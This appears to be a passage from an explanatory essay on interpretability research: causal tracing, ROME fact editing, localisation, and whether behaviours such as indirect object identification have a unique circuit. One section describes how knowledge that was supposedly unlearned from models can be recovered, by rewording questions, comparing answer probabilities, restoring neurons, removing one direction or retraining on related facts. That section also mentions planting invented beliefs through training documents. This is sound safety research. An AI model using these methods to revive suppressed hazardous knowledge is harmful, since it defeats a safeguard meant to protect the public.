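Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) contains the hidden neurons and works on one position at a time. Causal tracing is a form of patching that measures how much the activations at each position and layer contribute to a factual answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, show how it works on GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights:

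1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher saves all the activations.
2. In the noised run, the researcher adds random numbers to the activations with which the model starts at "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In a restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but copies one saved activation back into its place. The rest of the network runs as usual.
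4. The researcher does a restored run for every position and layer, which produces a map of where restoration helps most.

The probabilities for different facts start at different heights, so Hase and colleagues convert each result to a fraction of the damage repaired:

tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) ÷ (p clean − p noised)

If restoring one activation raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462, the effect would be (0.462 − 0.001) ÷ (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5. An effect of 0 means the restoration did nothing, and 1 means it returned the probability to 0.923.

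Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together, so the map is less precise than this description suggests. Hase and colleagues restored ten layers in the Space Needle example and five in most of their experiments. With five, a peak at layer 10 shows the effect of restoring layers 8 to 12 together.

Tracing helps explain why the model outputs "Seattle" rather than whatever it outputs when noise prevents it from identifying the subject.

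Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoration helped most at the end of the sentence in the last layers, as expected, since the model is about to answer, and at the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Needle") in the middle layers. Restoring the residual stream at that subject token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 of the 18.6 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at the same token brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention outputs brought back 1.6.

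In another test, they restored an activation but held the MLPs at the same token at their noised values. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring those in higher layers kept most of its effect. The low-layer activations had evidently affected the output through the middle-layer MLPs.

From this they proposed that the middle MLPs respond to a subject by adding stored properties of it to the residual stream, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold a given fact equally well, so they never claimed that each fact has its own special layer, though their editing method made it easy to think so.

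### From tracing to editing

Meng and colleagues tested their proposal by rewriting facts with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes the weights of a single MLP layer. They used the averaged traces to choose the layer. In GPT-J, the usual choice is layer 6.

Suppose that the aim is to make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME changes only the layer's second set of weights, which determines what its neurons add to the residual stream. It works in three steps:

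1. It finds a key, k, which is the average pattern of hidden activations at the last token of "Space Needle" when other text comes before the name.
2. It searches for a value, v, which is an output that makes the model answer "Paris" without much changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes the weights so that k now produces v, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

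In the simplest case, where k has length 1, the edited layer's output for any other key q is

new output = old output + (k · q) × (v − old output for k)

For the Space Needle, k · q is 1 and the output is v. A key perpendicular to k keeps its old output. A key whose dot product with k is 0.6, perhaps belonging to another landmark in Seattle, gets 60 per cent of the change. The full formula reduces these unintended changes by accounting for which patterns are common in Wikipedia text.

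Meng and colleagues tested the method with 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL. The model preferred the new answer in almost every case, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when the question was reworded. For similar subjects that the edits were not meant to change, it preferred the right answer 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before any edit. They also tried editing at other layers and tokens. On average, edits carried over to reworded questions best when made in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, close to where the average trace was strongest.

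Agreement between averages is weak evidence of agreement for individual facts. If half of all facts trace to layer 5 and half to layer 7, but layer 6 is the best layer to edit for all of them, the average trace gives the right layer even though every individual trace gives the wrong one.

### Does a fact's trace predict where to edit it?

Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They edited each fact with ROME at nine layers. They measured an edit's success by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. An edit that raises that probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5.

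The strength of a fact's trace at a layer was a poor guide to whether an edit there would succeed. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was close to zero at most layers. At layer 6 it was −0.13, so edits did very slightly worse where the trace was stronger. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. For many of the facts, the trace was strongest at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that editors normally use.

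This result is partly due to how well ROME works. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. Much of the variation that the choice of layer explains presumably comes from edits failing in the last layer. The correlation of −0.13 is therefore weaker evidence against tracing than it seems.

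But the result held up where success varied more. Hase and colleagues thought that tracing might be more useful for other kinds of edit, so they designed four tasks that resemble tracing more closely than planting a falsehood does. Their example is a sentence that begins "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

| Task | What the edit tries to do |
|---|---|
| Original task | make the model answer "Sweden" |
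| Tracing reversal | make it give the answer it gives when the subject is noised |
| Fact erasure | make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact amplification | make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact forcing | make it answer "Spain" even when the subject is noised |

They tried each task with ROME, with a related method that spreads its change over several layers, and with two versions of fine-tuning (further training on the desired answer). On average across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation in success, leaving much of it unexplained. Tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

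The clearest positive relationship was in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points. Fact forcing is the only task that uses the same kind of noised input as tracing. Even in that task, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. The erasure result is the most surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored ought to help someone remove it.

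Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they repeated the original comparison with a second dataset, with GPT-2 XL, with other measures of success, and with a localisation method that sets activations to zero.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Their explanation is that an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Suppose five layers each add 1 to Seattle's score, so it leads Paris by 5. An edit that adds 8 to Paris's score makes Paris win by 3, whether the edit is in layer 3, 9 or 17, so its success gives no information about which layers supported Seattle.

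Hase and colleagues sum up the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They see a difficulty with this idea, because it is odd that an edit should work in almost any layer when later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones and randomly reordering the layers badly damages a model. Meng and colleagues had cited contrary evidence that the order of layers can change with little effect.

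Hase and colleagues conclude that researchers tracing a fact and those editing it are answering different questions. Tracing concerns where activations carry information about the fact, while editing concerns where changing the weights would best alter the answer. They still see value in tracing, because it helped show the importance of MLPs at the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

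They also limit their conclusions to what they tested: short English prompts about simple relations, two models with at most 6 billion weights, and a particular set of methods. The results might differ for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

### Which presuppositions the result contradicts

The result contradicts the presupposition that the traced place is the best one to change. For these facts and models, edits there worked no better than edits elsewhere.

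The experiment did not test whether a fact is stored in only one place. The weights for a fact could all lie in one layer, and an edit in another layer could still override them. The same edits could also succeed if the fact were spread over five layers, as in the example with Seattle and Paris.

The experiment also did not test whether a network stores a fact in the same place where it carries information about it. At the start of their paper, Hase and colleagues treat the trace as evidence of where the fact is stored, and conclude that editing works best somewhere else. Later they describe it more cautiously, as evidence of where activations carry information. The cautious description seems better, because tracing manipulates activations and never changes a weight. Under that description, the trace may be entirely correct even though we still don't know where the fact is stored.

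"Where is this fact stored?" could therefore still have a true answer. The experiment justifies only the narrower conclusion that a strong trace in a layer is not a reason to expect edits there to work better.

It is also unclear what counts as one fact. Meng and colleagues found that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so altering both takes two edits. People would call these one fact. If the network stores them separately, asking where that fact is stored falsely presupposes a single location, even if each version has one.

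### Edits that work in random places

If edits can succeed almost anywhere, a successful edit is poor evidence that a researcher has found the right place. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this with truthfulness, using 817 questions that people often get wrong. Their model has 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that make up attention. Earlier researchers had picked the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished truthful from untruthful answers, and made the model more truthful by adding a fixed direction to those heads' outputs.

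The same kind of edit worked far better at the 16 chosen heads than at random sets of 16, which at first suggested that the choice of heads mattered a great deal. But the researchers had used the same activations to choose the heads and design the edit, so the edit may have suited the other heads badly.

Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the chosen heads worked about as well as training the whole model to be truthful, but editing random sets of 16 heads often worked just as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, none of which had stood out in the original search, editing that head alone was enough.

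They point out that "localised" can mean several things. In the weakest sense, it means only that an edit in some place can change the behaviour, which any successful edit trivially proves. In the strongest sense, it means that the place is unique or at least necessary, which would have to be true for someone to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few attention heads. They see no useful sense in which a behaviour is localised in a place where editing works no better than in a random one.

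Truthfulness is a general tendency rather than a single fact, so it may be easier to adjust from many places. The experiment is stronger evidence against a common method of proof than against any claim about the Space Needle. To show that a place is special, researchers need to try equally good edits elsewhere.

### One fact with several traces

Even the trace of a single fact may change with the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced three wordings of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL. "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" traced to layer 16, "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" to layer 12, and "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" to layer 20. Two wordings about the Space Needle traced to layers 18 and 14.

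Such a small demonstration can't show how common the problem is. If it is common, the question "Which layer does this fact trace to?" has no single answer, because the layer depends on the sentence as well as the fact.

Averaged traces are more stable than the trace of a single sentence. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models and found the same two locations in each: the last token of the subject in the early to middle layers, mainly in the MLPs, and the answer position in the upper layers, mainly in attention. Ablating the MLPs supported the first finding. The question "Where do models usually process the subject of a fact?" therefore seems to have a fairly general answer, even if a single trace is a poor guide to an individual fact.

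Benz and colleagues also describe an edit that did not simply replace the old fact. They converted the residual stream after each layer into a ranking of possible next tokens. When the original model completed "Elon Musk was born in", the first word of "South Africa" reached the top at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was at the top by layer 24. If the edit had only swapped one stored country for another, the new answer should have reached the top at about the same layer as the old one.

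A model may treat a planted fact as true in general or merely repeat it. A summary on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes tests of models that were trained further on invented documents. The training sometimes, but not always, produced what the researchers call genuine belief.

Researchers have continued to use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) traced facts in six versions of language models and edited the run of neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. This may still select reasonable layers, since average traces have often pointed to the early and middle layers where editing works. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) took a safer approach with Google's Gemma-2-2B. It reproduced the tracing experiments but also tested directly where editing works, by comparing edits in eight ranges of layers on the same 1,000 facts.

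### When a location might help

Better localisation may still help with a harder goal than changing the next word. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) is about unlearning, or changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. It divides the recall of a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, into two stages. In the lookup stage, MLPs add information about the athlete to the residual stream. In the extraction stage, later components pick out the sport and turn it into an answer.

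Causal tracing favours components with a large effect on the output, including those that only extract the answer. If an edit disables extraction but leaves the sport in the residual stream, the model fails the original question, but a differently worded question may still retrieve the sport by another route. The paper therefore hypothesises that edits at the lookup stage should be more robust. It identifies the lookup MLPs partly by checking from which layers a probe can predict the sport.

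This doesn't conflict with the results of Hase and colleagues. They asked whether tracing predicts how well an edit works immediately, including on reworded questions. *Mechanistic Unlearning* locates knowledge by a different method and examines whether someone can recover it later. Choosing a particular location could make knowledge harder to recover even if it doesn't improve the edit's immediate success.

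Progress has been slow partly because nobody knows the true location of a fact in an ordinary model. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that checking one localisation method against another is circular, because agreement between them doesn't show that either is correct. It also cites work from 2025 in which success at unlearning did not depend on changing the weights that localisation methods had selected.

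Before the model sees certain information, *LACUNA* fixes which weights will store it. For that information, "where is it stored?" has a true answer that the researchers know, so they can check whether an unlearning method changes the right weights. However, a method that finds facts confined to chosen weights might still fail on facts that ordinary training has spread more widely.

### Facts spread over readable neurons

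Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on their work, they had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts they tested. In a model with about 460,000 neurons, 273 is only 0.06 per cent. A fact can therefore involve many neurons rather than a single one, and still involve only a tiny part of the network.

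The neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. When Shone and Dunlap interfered with the neurons that help the model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. Borges was also a famous Latin American writer, so he fits the information that remained. Shone and Dunlap suggest that models may make some false statements because they lack a piece of knowledge and substitute something plausible.

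This is better evidence than the editing experiments against a fact being stored in a single place, because it tests what the existing answer depends on, while an edit shows only what can produce a new answer. But the number of neurons removed is not necessarily the number that store the fact, since some may only pass the answer onward and others may be backups that become important once other neurons are removed.

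The neurons a fact depends on may also be used for other facts. The neuron that promotes "John" helps the model name both a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. Removing it to make the model forget the program would also weaken an answer about the Bible. The question "Which neurons does this fact depend on?" can have a true answer even when no neuron is used only for that fact.

### Knowledge that is hidden rather than removed

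The difference between changing an answer and removing a fact matters in practice when researchers try to make a model unlearn something. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about computer security. The standard test has 1,987 multiple-choice questions with four options each. As 凤凰网 reports, some of the models scored close to 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing, when they had to choose a letter.

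Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. Some correct answers may sound more plausible than the alternatives, but it would be surprising if that alone explained a majority.

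The neuron activations suggested two ways the models could retain knowledge without showing it in their answers. In some models, text about computer security disrupted the rest of the computation. In others, the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers and then be suppressed near the end. Four unlearning methods produced this second pattern by increasing the activations of neurons that are active on all kinds of text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50.

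The researchers could also partly reverse the unlearning. In a few models, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some suppressed answers rank first again. For two other unlearning methods, removing a single direction from the activations made the right answer rank first on 72 to 84 per cent of questions, up from 32 to 47 per cent. Such a small change is unlikely to have put the knowledge back, so most of it must have survived the unlearning.

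Two other studies reached similar conclusions without looking at neurons. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on others that could not be worked out from the first set. Accuracy on those other facts returned to 88 per cent of its original level. A Microsoft Research study, presented in Hughes's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), found that models can pass standard tests of forgetting but reveal the information when researchers change the questions or use strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that researchers recovered the information in up to 84.3 per cent of tests.

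These findings don't show that removal is impossible. Nine of the 23 models did not rank the right answer first on most of the questions they used to get right, although that doesn't prove the knowledge was gone. The question "Where did the model store the fact that we removed?" presupposes that the fact was removed, which a low test score alone can't establish.

### The questions that replaced the original

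Researchers now have several questions in place of "where is this fact stored?", and each needs its own experiment. They also presuppose less than the original did:

| Question | How to test it | What it still presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Which activations bring the answer back? | causal tracing | restoring some activation helps, for this wording and this kind of noise |
| Where can an edit change the answer? | edit many layers and compare the results | at least one edit works without serious side effects |
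| Which neurons does the answer depend on, and what does each contribute? | remove neurons in groups and read their outputs | the group is small enough to study and its members have describable roles |
| Did the edit replace the old fact or override it? | compare how the old and new answers emerge through the layers | the edit changed the answer |
| Can anyone still recover the fact? | reword the question, compare answer probabilities, retrain on related facts | the model knew the fact before |
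| Did a localisation method find the right weights? | fix the location before training | the researchers really did confine the fact to those weights |

Changing a model's answer requires only one place where an edit works, but someone who wants to remove dangerous knowledge has to block every way the model can retrieve it.

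## Is there only one circuit for a behaviour?

Blocking every route to an answer requires first knowing which parts of the model produce it. To explain a whole behaviour rather than a single fact, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that produces the behaviour. A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A good model continues with "Mary", since John is the one giving.

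The question "What is the circuit for IOI?" presupposes that exactly one circuit passes whatever checks the researchers apply. If a second circuit also passes, the question has no true direct answer. Several recent studies have looked for such a circuit.

### How researchers find and check a circuit

Researchers first draw the network as a graph whose points are the attention heads and MLPs. A connection joins two points if the later one reads what the earlier one added to the residual stream. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and about 32,500 connections.

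ACDC, a method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, cuts connections one at a time:

1. The researcher pairs each text with a corrupted version that lacks the clue the model needs. For IOI, other names might replace "Mary" and "John".
2. Starting at the output and working backwards, the program picks a connection and replaces the activation it carries with the one from the corrupted text.
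3. If the model's probabilities change by less than a chosen threshold, the connection stays cut. Otherwise the program restores it.
4. The connections that remain at the end are the circuit.

Faster methods estimate the effects of all connections at once, or give each connection an on/off switch and train the switches.

The researcher then compares the circuit with the full network. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use four checks:

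- Faithfulness, which here means how close the circuit's probabilities are to the full network's.
- Sufficiency: how often the circuit gets the task right with everything else ablated.
- Necessity: how often the rest of the network gets it right with the circuit ablated. A low figure is good.
- Minimality: what share of all the connections the circuit uses.

The results depend on exactly which parts of the model researchers keep. Many studies keep every connection that leaves a selected component, including connections the search rejected. When Makou and colleagues did this in their largest model, the accuracy of one incomplete circuit rose by 85 percentage points.

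Adding a harmless connection to a circuit that passes the checks usually gives another circuit that passes, so the question is only interesting for circuits with no unnecessary connections. The checks don't guarantee that only one such circuit exists. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, list papers that set out to "discover the circuit" or describe "the curve circuit", but they know of none that states uniqueness as an assumption.

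### Two heads that can each do the job

Suppose a network has three attention heads and answers "Mary" whenever Mary's score is higher than John's. Heads 1 and 2 each add 2 to Mary's lead. Head 3 favours John, and the table shows what happens if it subtracts 1 or 3 from Mary's lead.

| Heads left in place | Mary's lead if head 3 takes away 1 | Mary's lead if head 3 takes away 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 1 |
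| 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 only | 2 | 2 |
| 2 only | 2 | 2 |
| 3 only | −1 | −3 |

When head 3 subtracts 1, heads 1 and 2 are each sufficient on their own. Neither is necessary, because the network still outputs "Mary" when only one of them is removed. A researcher who checks only for sufficiency will find two smallest circuits, but checking for necessity as well leaves just one, made up of heads 1 and 2 together. A stricter check can therefore make the presupposition that there is only one circuit true.

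The two checks don't always single out one circuit. When head 3 subtracts 3, heads 1 and 2 are each still sufficient alone, but now ablating either makes the network output "John". Heads 1 and 2 are therefore two circuits that each pass both checks and have no components in common.

The example also shows that a search can return the same circuit every time even when another circuit exists. In the network where head 3 takes away 1, a program that always tries cutting head 1 first will cut it, since Mary still leads, and must then keep head 2. A program that always tries head 2 first will cut that instead and keep head 1.

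### Every circuit in a very small network

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, so it outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They tested two ways of explaining such a network. A researcher can find a circuit and then work out what its neurons compute, or propose an algorithm and then look for neurons that carry out its steps. For the first approach, they counted a circuit as perfect if it made no errors when run by itself. They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and required the gates to fit together.

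For the second approach, they used a score called intervention interchange accuracy, which measures how well an algorithm aligns with a network. One algorithm for XOR is "at least one input is 1, and not both are". Suppose that someone thinks a certain neuron holds the step "both are 1". The test takes two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Run the algorithm on the base, but give the step the value it has for the source. If the base is 0 and 1 and the source is 1 and 1, "both are 1" becomes true and the output changes from 1 to 0.
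2. Run the network on the base, but patch in the neuron's activation from the source.
3. Check whether the two outputs agree.

The score for that step is

alignment = pairs of inputs on which the outputs agree ÷ all pairs of inputs

The four possible inputs form 16 pairs, so agreement on 12 of them gives a score of 0.75. An algorithm aligns perfectly if every step scores 1.

None of the four questions they asked about the XOR network had a single answer:

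| Question | What they found |
|---|---|
| Which circuit reproduces the behaviour? | 85 perfect circuits |
| What does a given circuit compute? | about 536 interpretations per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | both of the two they tried aligned perfectly |
| Which neurons carry out a given algorithm? | several possibilities for each, 159 in total |

In one circuit from another XOR network, a single neuron can have two meanings. A logic gate is either true or false, but an activation can take many values, so the researcher must choose a cutoff between true and false. The neuron means "the inputs are not both 1" if the cutoff is −0.003, and "neither input is 1" if it is 0.321. Either reading works if the readings of other neurons change to match.

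Different explanations of a behaviour don't always conflict, because two descriptions at different levels of detail can both be true. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a circuit always has interpretations at different levels, if only because the circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. Méloux and colleagues ruled out this kind of difference by fixing both the behaviour and the kind of simplification, so their explanations do conflict.

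Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one. But the number fell when a network of fixed size had to learn up to four logic gates at once, which suggests that spare capacity partly explains why there are so many. A language model has far more neurons than these networks but also far more to learn, so the toy results don't show whether it has many circuits for one behaviour.

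### Two circuits for the same sentences

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested whether a behaviour has only one circuit, using the smallest GPT-2. They trained an on/off switch for every connection until the model could do indirect object identification (IOI) with only the switched-on connections, setting the others to zero. Then they searched again, penalizing reuse of connections from the earlier circuit.

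Circuit A has 1,158 connections and circuit B has 1,289. Each produced the right name every time when run by itself. They share 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of the connections that appear in either circuit. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, though two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On the other eight tasks they tried, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent.

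Both circuits also pass the check for necessity. Ablating either reduces accuracy to about 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Ablating A has this effect even though it leaves 1,193 of B's connections in place and B can do the task alone. B may need the 96 connections it shares with A, or the thousands of connections outside both circuits may interfere with B, as head 3 did in the second version of the example.

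"Interpretability in the Wild", which introduced IOI, had already reported backup heads in GPT-2 that stay largely inactive until someone ablates the main ones. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits show a different kind of redundancy because they are all active while the model runs normally.

The experiment shows that each circuit can do the task alone, with everything else set to zero. The full model never runs that way, so the experiment doesn't quite establish that it uses each circuit. A search that adjusts 32,500 switches until the right names come out could assemble a combination that the full model doesn't rely on. Similarly, Wang and Veitch found that edits worked at randomly chosen attention heads once they had trained each edit for its head.

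Other methods also gave different circuits, even without a penalty for overlap. Attention heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, yet when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which ACDC tested them, it returned different circuits. These had an average of 353 connections, of which only 174 appeared in every circuit. With a faster method, changing only the names in the sentences changed the circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports more generally that replacing the examples with others that mean the same can produce a substantially different circuit.

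As with the agreement circuit, more circuits also pass when the contrast class is narrower, because a narrower class is easier to satisfy. When Chen and colleagues trained circuits only to prefer the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6 per cent. The lowest overlap rose to 34 per cent when circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word.

### Looking for an indispensable core

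All the circuits for a behaviour might still share a small essential part. To look for one, Chen and colleagues found 20 circuits for IOI, averaging 929 connections each. Only 11 connections were in all 20.

With only those 11 connections active, the model still chose the right name more than 90 per cent of the time. This is stronger evidence for a common core than the low overlap suggests. Three of the 11 scored 86.7 per cent by themselves. They form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to an attention head in one of the last layers, and then to the output.

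| Connections ablated in the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| any one of the three | 99.8 to 99.9 per cent |
| any two | 31.3 to 31.6 per cent |
| all three | 31.2 per cent |

Cutting any one of the three connections breaks the chain but barely changes the model's answers, so the model must have another route to the answer. Cutting a second connection makes the model choose the wrong name more often than not. The first cut had already broken the chain, so the three connections evidently matter for other routes as well.

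When Chen and colleagues removed all three core connections from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3 per cent. When they searched for new circuits without those connections, none they found scored above 80 per cent. But IOI sentences come in two patterns, with the giver's name either first or second in the opening clause. When the researchers trained a separate circuit for each pattern, neither circuit needed the core. Whether IOI has an indispensable part therefore depends on whether it counts as one behaviour or two.

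Chen and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a network can have several accurate circuits with little overlap. In their proof, each connection contributes something to the final scores, and many different selections of connections add up to nearly the same total. Even thirty connections have more than a billion subsets. If the right answer scores well above the others, a small difference between totals won't change the network's answer.

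### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

When a circuit is made up of neurons rather than connections, researchers can check every subset of a small group. Yavuz (2026) did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, after Cammarata's essay described a group of 18 neurons whose removal changed a model's answer about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". He wanted to know how many neurons in such a group are needed, and whether other neurons would work instead.

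Yavuz asked three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, but to find it the model has to identify the main character, Simba. He selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a run on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" He then patched each of the 4,096 subsets of the 12 in the same way, and did the same for other two-step questions.

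Patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did. The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. For some other questions, a single neuron was enough.

In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases in which the right answer led by less than 4 points, but in only 4 of the 13 in which it led by more. Yavuz chose the 4-point cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirmation, but arithmetic makes it plausible. If four neurons can each reduce the lead by 1.5, any two of them will overturn a lead of 2, so there are two separate pairs that can change the answer. Overturning a lead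 of 5 takes all four neurons, which leaves none for a second subset.

As with edits, a group of neurons that can change an answer isn't necessarily the group that produced it. Patching the same neurons with activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the right answer's lead, so part of the effect is just disruption. The search covered only the 12 selected neurons, so a question with no separate subsets among them could still have some among other neurons.

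In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to help a smaller model answer questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, while ablating random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for reworded questions and new countries. But when he replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the lead changed by at most about 1 per cent. The neurons had nearly the same activations whichever capital the question was about. The model depended on those activations, but Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about particular capitals, such as Paris or Stockholm.

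### "The circuit" and "for this behaviour"

A group of neurons like that could turn up in the circuits for many tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how often this happens with six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions, in five language models. They ran the analysis once with whole attention heads and MLPs as the units, and once with single neurons. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10 per cent of units with the largest estimated effect. The task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of the examples.

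They measured two things:

- Consistency is the average share of an example's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
- Specificity is the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average loss when they ablate the circuits for the other five tasks.

| Kind of circuit | Consistency (median) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| components | 88.6 per cent | 0.7 percentage points |
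| neurons | 3.9 per cent | 29.4 percentage points |

The circuits made of components were almost the same from one example to the next, but ablating the addition circuit damaged indirect object identification (IOI) about as much as ablating IOI's own circuit. The two circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs. In one model, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Ablating a circuit made of neurons mostly damaged its own task, but the neurons differed from one example to the next. Features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons in the one model where they were tested.

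The question "what is the circuit for addition?" assumes that there is one circuit and that it is specific to addition. Analysing components gives close to a single circuit, but it isn't particularly specific to addition. The circuits found among neurons are specific to addition, but there isn't really just one. The agreement circuit of about 100 neurons that Arora and colleagues found may not have shown this problem because it was tested only on sentences with the same pattern as those used to find it.

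The discovery method also made a large difference. Two methods applied to the same task gave component circuits with an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while one of those methods applied to different tasks gave circuits with an overlap of 0.56. In this comparison, the circuits depended more on the method than on the task.

### Different circuits, one mechanism?

Makou and colleagues offer a way to keep part of the presupposition that a behaviour has only one circuit. Two circuits may have different connections and still compute the same thing. If so, a behaviour could have many circuits but only one mechanism.

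One study tested this with a copying task, in which the model should produce D after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". It varied only how common the words were, and used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. In the largest model, circuits for words of different frequencies overlapped by only 37 per cent on average, but circuits for words of the same frequency overlapped by only 38 per cent. The low overlap between frequencies therefore does not show that the model copies rare and common words differently.

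To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all the frequency conditions, then added those found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy improved. In the largest model, it improved by 75.6 percentage points on words of that frequency and by 73.3 points on other words, so connections that looked specialised for rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

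They also patched activations from a run on rare words into a run on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the patched activations at least 94 per cent of the time. The shared connections included the heads known to copy sequences. Some of these heads record which word came before each word, and later heads use that record to find the earlier match and copy what followed it.

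To check that such tests can detect more than one mechanism, Makou and colleagues trained small networks with two rules, one for copying from the text and one for answering from a memorised table, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 per cent and were interchangeable, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 21 per cent, and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

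This is strong evidence that differences between circuits can be accidents of the search, but it covers only one narrow kind of difference. The copying task has only one rule by design, and a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement repeated only some of the tests. Makou and colleagues say their results leave open whether a model also has several independent routes to the same answer, and that settling this would require ablating several circuits in a targeted way. Nobody has run their tests on Chen and colleagues' circuits A and B, which overlap far less than any of theirs.

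A single circuit can also contain more than one mechanism, so the number of circuits is a poor guide to the number of mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that one circuit for two tasks could be about as faithful as a separate circuit for each, even though it combined the mechanisms for both tasks. It also found that circuits for variants of one task sometimes worked poorly on each other's examples.

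### What to ask instead

The simplest rewording is to ask for *a* sufficient circuit. This presupposes only that at least one exists, and any circuit that passes the checks for sufficiency is a true answer. Méloux and colleagues cite van Fraassen for the pragmatic view that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict or control what they care about. The answer should still include the checks the circuit passed, the texts used, and what replaced the ablated activations, since a circuit can pass with one choice and fail with another.

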